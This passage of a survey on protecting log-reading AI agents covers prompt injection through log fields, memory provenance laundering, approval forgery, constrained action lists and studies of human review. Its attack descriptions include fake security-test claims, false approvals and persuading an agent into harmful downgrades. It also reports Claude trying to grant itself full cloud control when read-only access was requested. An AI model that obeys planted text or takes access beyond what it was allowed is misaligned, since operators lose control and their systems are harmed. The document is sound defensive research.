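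The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used for tuning, and an attacker can look for text unlike them. Xu and colleagues also proved that an input the model barely attends to can still determine its answer. Such estimates are therefore a risky basis for allowing a serious action, though they could help an operator decide which steps to review. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tool that checks runs afterwards for influences that survive paraphrasing or that only affected which branch an agent took.

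### What a fixed set of answers limits

Suppose the club lets an isolated model read each alert and answer only "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", and endorses the answer so that the planner can act on it. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, or about 1.58 bits for three options. An attacker therefore can't use the answer to pass an address, a command or a sentence to the planner, however badly the planted text misleads the model.

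But the attacker may still be able to choose the answer, and the damage depends on what the club's software does with it.

| Answer | What the software does | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Closes the alert | Nobody investigates a break-in |
| Suspicious | Opens a ticket | Many false tickets hide a real one |
| Malicious | Disconnects the web server | The website goes down |

In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, false claims of authority misled a model even when it had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Endorsing its answers would have marked the wrong ones as trusted. The club can reduce the harm by changing the middle column so that, for example, "benign" lowers an alert's priority instead of closing it.

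*Trident* limits the total influence of such answers to a budget of β bits, and each answer uses up its number of bits. Reports that a step succeeded or failed can also depend on untrusted data, so they use up a second budget, σ. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can choose between at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. The proof, which was also checked in Lean, doesn't assume that any of the models behave well.

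The bound is very loose in practice. A typical run on *Trident*'s own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of answers, and 19 bits allow 524,288 possible combinations of answers. One bit is enough for an attacker if it decides between two permitted actions, one of which is harmful. The budgets were also too high to run out in the main experiments, so other parts of the design stopped the attacks.

### Testing the approach on incident investigation

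An investigator's next step should depend on what the last record contained. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes an incident-response system that follows written procedures but branches according to its intermediate results. A program written before anyone has read the log can include only the branches that the planner anticipated.

*Trident*'s benchmark, ReplanInject, tests this difficulty with office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan legitimately depends on untrusted content, as when a user asks the agent to deal with the requests in a supplier's email. *Trident*'s planner never reads the email. It gets information about the email through questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and handles everything else in it as values it cannot see. Before any model reads the email, a separate model writes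 the rules for the task from the user's request alone. Some actions outside those rules go to the user for approval. The table gives results under attack with GPT-4.1, assuming that the user approves every action sent for approval.

| Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, asking the user | 36.6% | 6.5% |
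| *Trident*, asking the user | 54.2% | 4.1% |

No attack succeeded against either of the last two designs if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. *Trident*'s advantage isn't consistent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks (75.2% against 64.4%). *Trident* also did much worse on the 18 tasks that most resemble an investigation, where the actions to take depend on the content. Under attack, it completed only 22% to 41% of them, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1, it cost about eight times as much per run as an unprotected agent.

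None of these tasks involves logs, but the same method could answer many of the questions in an investigation at the garden club.

| Question | Where the permitted answers come from | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Which server is affected? | The asset list | Point to a healthy server |
| Which account did the intruder use? | The staff directory | Point to another account |
| Did a password-guessing attempt succeed? | Yes or no | Cause a wrong answer |
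| What does this unfamiliar error mean? | No list exists | Write a false explanation |

The first three would let the planner follow the evidence from server to account without reading untrusted text. Hidden values can help with names that aren't on any list. For example, if an intruder left a file with an odd name, the planner could search the other servers for that file without seeing the name.

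The last question is a more serious problem, because the decisive clue in an investigation is often something nobody thought to ask about. A planner that receives only answers to its own questions will miss that clue. If the planner reads the clue directly, its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer make trusted decisions about repairs.

Operators can avoid this choice by dividing the work according to the damage each action could do. The policies that Costa and colleagues describe require a trusted decision only for consequential actions. An investigating agent could therefore read the whole log, follow any clue and run any number of searches, but it could not change anything, and everything it produced would be labelled U. At the end, it would name a server from the asset list and a repair from a list that the club had approved in advance. A separate program would check both and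 carry out the repair once.

An agent that looks up a customer's email address on an outside website discloses the address to that site, so outgoing queries need secrecy labels. Some tools have a model write code to search the logs. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes one that first shows the model sample lines, any of which an attacker could have written. The tool runs the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the code can't access the network, write files or start other programs. Even so, text planted in the logs might lead the model to write a search that skips the attacker's records.

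A list of approved repairs would have blocked Pasquini and colleagues' malicious package source, because no operator would have approved it. The list might not have stopped their most successful repair, the downgrade to a vulnerable version. Returning to the previous version is a normal response to a bad update, so the club may well have listed it, and a false explanation in the log could still persuade the investigating agent to choose it.

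## How summaries and stored memory lose track of their sources

An integrity label applies to a particular piece of text, but agents keep replacing the text in their context. When the context fills up, a model compresses the older parts into a summary. When a task ends, many agents save short notes, called memories, which the software adds to the context of later tasks. The new text has a label only if the software gives it one. Without a label, a stranger's claim can reappear weeks later as if the operator's own agent had established it.

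### One claim, from a log field to a later task

Suppose the garden club's agent investigates the morning when a guest account gained administrator rights and a visitor's browser name contained a false claim about a staff security test.

| Stage | Content | What a reader can learn about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Log record | A browser name with a claim that staff are running a security test | The server recorded it at 09:14, in a field that visitors fill in |
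| Incident summary | A guest account gained administrator rights during a staff security test | It came from the web server's log |
| Stored memory | The club runs security tests on its web server | Nothing |
| Later task | An alert about another new administrator, closed as routine testing | The agent relied on its memory |

The summary combined the visitor's claim with a genuine event that the server had recorded a minute earlier. The memory then described one morning's test as a regular practice. The log record still passes every integrity check, but the agent handling the later alert never reads that record.

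A model can judge a source correctly but fail to convey that judgement in its summary. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models sets of five web pages that all repeated an invented fact from one weak source. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weakness in 97 of 100 cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the fact as established. When GPT-4o's judgement was attached as a separate field, only 3 did.

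The field's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the judgement in it. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 23 of the weak sources, and attaching its judgements still left 73 wrong answers. When Jiao and colleagues attached incorrect judgements, the next model followed them in 159 of 164 cases. In Tenet's demonstration, the same kind of handoff let a false repair pass from Sentry's agent to a second agent.

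### AuthMem-Bench: the same claim from different sources

Consolidation is the step in which a model condenses a conversation or task into statements for later use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) gave the name "authority collapse" to a failure in this step, in which the stored statement keeps a claim but loses the source's limits on how that claim may be used. This can happen even when the claim is true. For example, a calendar tool may correctly report that a time is free, but that doesn't mean the user has decided to book it.

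Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, consists of 350 pairs of conversations built from 50 customer-service histories. In one pair, a customer asks about an airline's cancellation policy, and the two conversations are identical except for the source of her home city. In the first, she mentions that it is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, a lookup tool returns the policy along with a third party's report that she lives in Asterhaven, which she never confirms. A later task needs her home city, and the agent may use the stored value only if she supplied it.

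The researchers tested each of seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims gained authority that their source didn't have. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims.

On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and stored 17.8% with added authority. The last figure understates the problem because it is a share of all the claims, including those left out. Among stored claims, about two in three lost their limits. When the researchers made the models store the claim, 55.8% gained authority. Adding an instruction to preserve the source reduced this to 9.9%.

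The team then gave models a ready-made memory and measured what they did with it.

| What the model received | Prohibited actions taken | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and the least trusted label from its whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
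| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source in the sentence and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the memory contained only the claim, the models acted about equally often whether or not they were allowed to, because the two memories were identical. The general warning and the least trusted label made them act less often in both cases. Only a correct label for the individual claim stopped most of the prohibited actions without stopping the permitted ones. The exception was GPT-5.4 mini, which still took 33.1% of the prohibited actions when it had the label but no source in the sentence.

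In a final test, Zhan and colleagues ran the whole process from conversation to action. A model picked the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary code assigned a label based on whether the user, the assistant or a tool had produced it. Prohibited actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, while the agent completed as many permitted tasks as before. The cases came from only 50 base conversations, so a true rate of a few percent is still possible.

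This method gives everything a tool returns the same label, so the club would need to label each log field before consolidation.

### Confident wording and stated sources

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found in June that how confidently a memory was worded influenced models more than the source it named. In the main test, an agent granted or denied access based on a stored note that falsely listed an employee, Alice, as having administrator clearance. Kwon varied the note's wording and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini.

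| Wording of the false note | Requests wrongly granted, by model |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% for all five |
| Flat statement with a forged official source | 81% for all five |
| Flat statement attributed to a user | 47% to 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 68% to 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% to 40% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% to 1% |

Naming an ordinary user as the source affected only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the word "reportedly" had almost no effect, although a careful writer would use it for a claim found in a log.

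Memory products often remove the doubt from remarks they store. Two of them, mem0 and LangMem, turned a casual remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement in all five phrasings that Kwon tried, while a store that kept the remark word for word did not. This also causes harm without an attacker. When Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a session the memory product didn't process, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

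Adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's flat statement reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Directly instructing the agent to distrust the memory stopped wrong decisions about access, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Instructing the model that writes the memories to keep the speaker's doubts in the sentence itself worked better, cutting wrong grants from 45% to 10%. This helps when the speaker is honestly uncertain, but it doesn't stop an attacker who writes a confident sentence.

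The scenarios were few and artificial, and the models are no longer current. In a smaller check, the stronger GPT-5.4 treated nearly all the hedges, including "reportedly", as signs of uncertainty.

### A firewall between memory and tools

A month later, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, proposed a defence that doesn't depend on how a model interprets a memory's wording. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall stores each memory with fields for its source, its trust level and the changes it has been through. Software fills in these fields from its own records, and the model that writes the memory can't change them. The levels, from lowest to highest, are

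unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source, as in the rules for combining integrity labels. When a trusted tool returns outside text, the text keeps its lower trust level, so a visitor's words would stay labeled "external" even though they came from the club's own log store.

The firewall then checks the arguments of each tool call. Suppose the agent proposes to point the club's domain at a new server address:

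1. The firewall looks for the memories that supplied the address. It uses the memory's identifier if the call includes one, and otherwise looks for a memory whose recorded details match the address.
2. It finds that the address came from a log and has the level "external". If several memories match, it uses the least trusted.
3. It looks up the level that the action needs. Reading requires "external", while purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require "user-confirmed".
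4. It refuses the change until the user confirms it for that address.

When each argument is matched individually, a confirmed memory about something else, such as the club's choice of hosting company, does not count as confirmation of the attacker's address.

In one set of tests, attacks using planted memories succeeded 93.3% of the time without a defence. With the firewall, none succeeded, and every action that the user had confirmed still worked. That set had only 30 attacks and 12 harmless cases, and the result follows almost directly from the rule. Tests that removed parts of the design were more informative. When the memory's text described its source but nothing enforced the limits, attacks on memories written by two smaller models succeeded 96.7% and 100% of the time. Enforcement without reliable source records blocked the attacks but, in most settings, also blocked all the harmless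 actions.

The firewall depends on the accuracy of its own records. With 20% of the source information missing, no attack succeeded, but the completion rate for harmless actions fell to 81.4%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through.

### Whether source labels help

All three studies found that consolidation can remove a claim's source, and that naming the source in the text is weak protection. Their results differ on labels shown to the model. Zhan and colleagues' labels stopped most prohibited actions, while Kwon's tag and the firewall's readable source descriptions often failed. This may be partly because an authority label specifies what a claim may be used for, while "unverified" only means that nobody checked it. The studies also used different models.

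*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared visible and enforced labels on six recent models in November. Each model worked as an office assistant in 60 simulated sessions, in which outside documents contained false payment details, false contacts and unwanted instructions. The table gives the share of 150 planted items that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
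|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

How well visible labels work therefore depends heavily on the model, which explains much of the disagreement. The simulated user approved one in ten harmful requests, and these approvals account for Llama's remaining 5%. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the visible labels.

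When a trusted and an untrusted memory were both available and the model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The failures came when the model had only untrusted information. This is common in log analysis, where the only explanation of an unfamiliar error may be the one in the log.

Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement also reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number, required one exchange with the user, after which the software treated it as the user's own statement. An agent that learns most of its facts from logs would need many more of these exchanges.

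### Recording what happens at each transfer

To enforce labels, the harness has to record them every time it moves text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls each move a state transfer and specifies what the harness should record. In its design, the records go in a hash chain that the agent can't edit.

| Transfer | What the harness records | Check without a model | Check that needs a model |
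|---|---|---|---|
| Observing content | Its source, labels and hash, and the tool call that returned it | Whether the labels carried over | None |
| Compressing the context | Which identifiers and user restrictions survived, and a pointer to the full transcript | Whether each identifier is still there | Whether a reworded restriction still has the same meaning |
| Writing a memory | The pieces of text it came from, their labels and the writer | Whether the rules allow that source | Which authority label fits the claim |
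| Consolidating memories | The entries that went in, and any that the new one replaces | Whether the sources are on record and still valid | Which authority label fits the result |
| Acting | The tool, its arguments, where they came from and the approval used | Whether the rules and permissions allow it | What the action would probably cause |

User restrictions need a separate record because compression often drops them. In one benchmark that the paper cites, compressed contexts kept only 17% of them on average. For example, compression could drop the club's instruction never to close an alert about a new administrator.

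A check that relies on a model gives attackers another target, because that model may read planted text. The design reduces this risk by extracting a list of the user's restrictions before any untrusted content enters the context. After compression, a model compares the summary with the list, and if anything is missing, fixed code either blocks or repairs the summary.

The deliberate faults in the paper's test runs included forged sources, lost restrictions, authority collapse and the agent reusing an approval after a rollback. The full records exposed 98.3% of the faults. Checks without a model exposed 91.7%, but missed cases where rewording removed a restriction. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%. None of these three methods raised a false alarm in another 120 runs without a fault, but OpenTelemetry's format did in 35% of them because it doesn't record approvals.

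The cheap checks therefore did most of the work. The researchers have not yet tested the system on agents in production.

### Separate summaries, pointers and expiry dates

If a summary mixes trusted and untrusted material, the combining rule makes the whole summary untrusted. The club can avoid this by producing one summary from the fields the server wrote and another from visitors' text. Any conclusion an agent draws from both is still untrusted, but the server's measurements remain usable on their own.

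Motwani found that mixing trusted and untrusted memory also makes the assistant lose information that users have given it. When labels were visible but not enforced, the software merged a user's answer with untrusted notes on the same subject. The answer became untrusted and later expired, so the assistant asked for it again. Of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted memory separate ended the repeated questions.

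Each summary and memory should also keep a pointer to the original records. In the *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests, models could often correct a wrong memory that still included its source material, and the strongest model always did, but no model corrected one whose source material had been removed.

Pointers to sources are easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a product whose consolidation step copied only a fixed list of fields and silently dropped other source information, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers added an automatic test that fails if the information disappears. A pointer is also useless once somebody deletes the record it points to, so a memory should expire no later than that record.

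Expiry limits how long a planted claim stays in memory, but the agent can still use the claim before it expires. Expiry also removes useful facts. In Motwani's work, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions, and with enforcement, three models that had never lacked a needed detail lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests. The expiry period should start at the original event. If each new summary restarts the period, an old claim can last indefinitely.

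### Revoking everything that came from a false record

If the club learns that there was no security test, correcting the incident summary won't change the memory derived from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and a model then answered 90.7% of related questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

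The software needs a record of each memory's source to find the leftovers. At the end of Motwani's runs, the software tried to retract every document that had contained a planted item. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, depending on the model, while none remained with source records. But the source labels covered whole sessions, so a retraction could also have removed genuine facts from the same session. The experiment didn't measure that loss.

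A complete record of sources isn't always necessary. Suppose either a burst of failed logins or a warning from a network sensor would be enough for the club to conclude that its server is under attack. If both occurred, the conclusion survives a correction to the login data. Chae and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it is enough to record a set of inputs that would by themselves force the conclusion. In their tests, a model that recorded only the inputs it identified as important captured about half of the links in long chains of reasoning, but following those links found 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair. Following the same number of randomly chosen links found about two-thirds.

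This saves work when the errors are accidental and the reasoning follows fixed rules. It is riskier with planted text, which can affect how a model words a conclusion without being one of the reasons for it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which records everything the model saw as a source of whatever it then wrote. Adding this method to mem0 took about 140 lines of code. Revocation then also removes some harmless memories, so the system writes new summaries from the remaining sources. If the model reads less text at a time, each false record affects fewer memories.

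The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists raw logs, search indexes, cached prompts and shared memories among the places where deleted information may remain. In mem0, deleting a memory writes its old text into a separate history database.

But the club wants to keep the false claim as evidence of what the visitor did. *PACMI* (2026) describes a design that marks a memory and its dependents as no longer valid but keeps their text for investigators. The agent's searches should exclude these entries unless someone asks for them.

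Revocation also doesn't reopen the alert that the agent closed as routine testing. If the harness recorded which memories each action relied on, the club can list every alert the agent closed for that reason and have a person check them again.

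## Keeping approval for actions outside the log

A log record can't authorize an action, even if its author is known and its signature is valid. Suppose the garden club's chair has the authority to approve changes to the web server, and someone comments on a ticket that she has approved one. The comment doesn't authorize the change, even if it is true. An agent that acts on true comments of this kind will also act on false ones, because it can't tell them apart by reading them.

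A log record that describes an approval therefore doesn't count as one. Before a change, software has to look up the approval in a separate place that only people entitled to approve changes can write to.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an old fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler used its own permission to write over the billing data.

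A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, and didn't have one.

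An agent that reads logs is in the compiler's position. In the Ghostjacking demonstration, the agent could change the company's domain settings, which the author of the blocked request could not do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent is harder to protect than a compiler, because the request is hidden in content and the program deciding what to do with it is probabilistic. Authority also passes through several people and programs. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and text in a message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

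David C argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable", and so recommends limiting actions in ways that don't depend on a model. One rule, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Anyone on the internet can write to a public web log. Under this rule, an agent that read the club's log could do only what a visitor can do, and it would need authority from somewhere else to make any repair.

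### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Many agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, control which tools a model can see. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that this doesn't establish whether a particular use of a tool is allowed. If an agent has a refund tool, something still has to decide whether it may refund a given amount to a given account. Checking the format doesn't help, because an attacker's account number is formatted the same way as a customer's.

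Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limited the available tools, but none checked the values in each call against an authorisation policy by default, though developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

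ScopeGate refuses anything that its policy doesn't explicitly allow, including calls that cause an error. A bug in an early version shows why this matters. That version rejected a payment only if the amount was greater than the limit, so it allowed the special value "not a number", which is never greater than anything. The corrected version requires a finite number within the permitted range. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal.

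The policy must come from a source the model cannot influence. If the model could add an account to the list, text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list.

### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) compared this kind of check with defences that rely on a model's judgement. The benchmark has 130 scenarios in which an agent manages a computer network. In each, the agent receives a legitimate task and one piece of operational text, such as a log, alert or ticket, and proposes one call to one of six simulated tools.

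Forty scenarios are harmless. Forty contain weak attacks, which are open instructions to ignore policy, and another forty contain strong ones, such as false approvals, false emergencies and false updates to a runbook. The last ten contain a genuine approval, so the agent should change the network's configuration. They are needed because a defence that blocked every change would otherwise appear to work very well.

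The researchers tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in a total of 240 attack runs and 30 runs with an approved change. The table shows how often the final action was unsafe.

| Defence | Weak attacks | Strong attacks | All attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
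| Instructions repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Delimiters around the text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call to judge the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against the approval record | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The best model-based defence made a second call to the same model, giving it the task and the proposed action but not the planted text. The second call also had no access to the approval record, so it could judge only whether an action seemed reasonable. With this defence, the rate of unsafe actions averaged 10%, but 23 of the 24 unsafe actions came from Qwen, one from Mistral and none from Llama.

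The ban stopped every unauthorised configuration change, but it also blocked all 30 legitimate ones. It did not stop 12 unsafe actions, all of which exposed the layout of the internal network through a read-only tool. The instructions in the prompt also failed here in 11 of the 12 runs.

The successful defence was ordinary code. It allowed a configuration change only if a separate record showed that

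- someone had approved the change, and the record had a change number;
- the current time was within the approved maintenance window;
- the tool, the device and the exact change matched the proposal.

An attacker who wrote "approved by the network manager" in a ticket changed none of these fields, and a genuine approval for one device couldn't be used on another. In a further test, the researchers altered one or two fields of each approval in nine ways, and the code blocked all 90 altered versions.

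The zero observed failures follow almost directly from the design, because no attack scenario had a valid approval. The published upper bound of 1.58% on the true failure rate therefore adds little. It is more informative that the check blocked none of the 30 approved changes. The 99.2% share of useful actions in the attack runs is inflated, because when the code blocked a proposal it usually fetched some logs instead, and the scoring often counted that as useful.

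The scenarios were synthetic, the models were small, and each run ended after one action. A stronger model would probably have proposed fewer unsafe changes, but the check would work the same way because it doesn't depend on which model made the proposal.

### If the approval record is wrong

Shayoni and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the approval record. If the record is forged, out of date or filled in incorrectly, the code will allow the wrong change, and no model will review the decision.

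An intruder could forge an approval by taking over a manager's account. The club could also weaken the approval process by giving its agent permission to edit the change system, perhaps so that the agent can file its own requests. The agent could then propose a change, approve it and carry it out. The agent should be able to submit a request but not set the field that marks the request as approved. Automation that copies the approved device or change from the text of a ticket also weakens the process, because whoever wrote the ticket then controls part of the approval.

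Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation. Keeping it fixed stops an attacker from changing the rules midway, but it's awkward when an agent works for hours and a manager may withdraw an approval in that time. It would be safer to read the live approval record just before each action, through a connection that the agent can't redirect.

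An approval can also be genuine but mistaken. If the chair reads the agent's report, believes a false explanation from the log and approves the repair, every field will still match.

### A closed list of actions

Unlike planned changes, emergency responses to a break-in usually have no approval record. For these emergencies, an operator can decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may request.

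*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes such a design, by Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues. Their model never writes a command. It chooses from six intents: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the operator has prepared. If the model wanted to block the visitor who requested the tulip page, the steps would be as follows:

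1. The model outputs the intent "block IP" and the address 203.0.113.7.
2. The managing software checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the form of an IP address.
3. It inserts the address into a prewritten command for the operating system in question.
4. It checks that the finished command uses a permitted program and contains no characters that could turn it into a different command.

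A planted text can still influence the model's choice of intent and target, but not the form of the command.

The design also screens the model's input and output with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit. With a 14-billion-parameter open model, the toolkit raised recall (the proportion of attacks detected) from 25% to 94.5% and blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is acceptable when a person will review the response anyway, but not for deciding whether to let somebody log in. Adding a smaller model as a first filter cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58%.

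All 200 test attacks came from general collections of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot produce harmful content. The researchers put them in log formats and disguised 50 of them further. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the screen catches false explanations written for an operations agent. If the screen misses them, the list of intents matters more.

### Permitted actions that still do harm

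Koutidis and colleagues also ran three simulated intrusions, with 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. All required manual approval, and none ran. In the password-guessing attack, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In the second intrusion, it proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field. The software would have rejected this target because it didn't have the expected form, but the same check would have accepted the number of any other running process.

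In the third intrusion, the attacker used a valid account. The right response was to disable the account, but the model proposed four times to block the attacker's address instead. The researchers count this failure as contained because the action was on the approved list, but the attacker could have logged in again from another address.

| Permitted action | Wrong choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
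| Block an address | A proxy that many visitors share | Visitors lose access to the site |
| Stop a process | The database | The site goes down |
| Disable a user | The administrator handling the incident | The response slows down |
| Quarantine a file | A file the website needs | Pages fail |

The club can easily prevent some of these by keeping a list of addresses, accounts and processes that the agent may never act on, and by making every block expire after an hour. The design by Koutidis and colleagues limits how many actions the software takes at once and how soon it can act on the same target again. But no list can identify the right target among the permitted ones, because that depends on what happened.

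### Read-only tools and least privilege

Read-only credentials are a firmer limit than *LogJack*'s instruction not to execute fixes, because they block changes whatever the model outputs. An operator who mainly wants faster diagnosis loses little by giving the model only read access.

Reading can also do harm, as the network layouts in *NetInjectBench* show. The danger is greatest if the agent can also send messages or fetch web pages, since it could pass on what it has read. Some tools that look read-only can also make changes. For example, a general command line can delete files even if the operator intended it only for searching, so the read-only limit has to be in the credential or the tool's code.

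The wider rule is least privilege, which means a program should have only the permissions its task requires. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and other national cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which puts privilege first in its list of risks. In July, ASD (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's privileges gradually.

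The rule is hard to follow because broad permissions are convenient. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped it. Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or turned them off for shell commands.

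Narrow permissions also prevent the agent from repairing faults that nobody anticipated. The operator can grant temporary permission during an incident, but somebody has to decide whether to do so, probably in a hurry and based on the agent's own report.

### How much human approval catches

To test how well people review an agent's commands, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

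Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on systems they cared about, and engineers might be more careful with their own servers. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which include many of an operations agent's repairs.

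Approval fails partly because prompts appear too often or show too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

It would help to ask less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands, although they may simply find more to dislike in a plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends different rules for different levels of risk and a way to undo mistakes. The club's rules might look like this:

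| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search the logs | Automatic |
| Restart the web server | Automatic, once per incident |
| Return to an earlier software version | A person approves the exact version and machine |
| Delete log records | Held until a person has reviewed the request |
| Change domain settings | The agent has no credential for this |

The rule on deleting records follows the agencies' joint guidance. TechInformed reports that the guidance recommends quarantining deletion requests until a person approves them. Otherwise, an attacker could use the agent to remove evidence of the attack.

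### What the reviewer should see

Suppose a visitor plants a false explanation in the club's log, claiming that the web server's new version causes errors and that the previous version fixes them. The agent relies on this and asks the chair to approve the downgrade. If she sees only the agent's summary, the downgrade will seem to follow from the diagnosis, because both came from the visitor and she has nothing to compare them with.

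People also tend to trust an agent they have given a task. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that attackers had compromised, on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or reviewing code. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. Technical professionals did no better than others (6.8% against 9.6%). A warning that interrupted the work raised the overall figure to 25%, but such a warning requires software that has already detected something suspicious.

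*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *NetInjectBench*, tested what a reviewer should see. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

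| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| That, the user's restriction and a full log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

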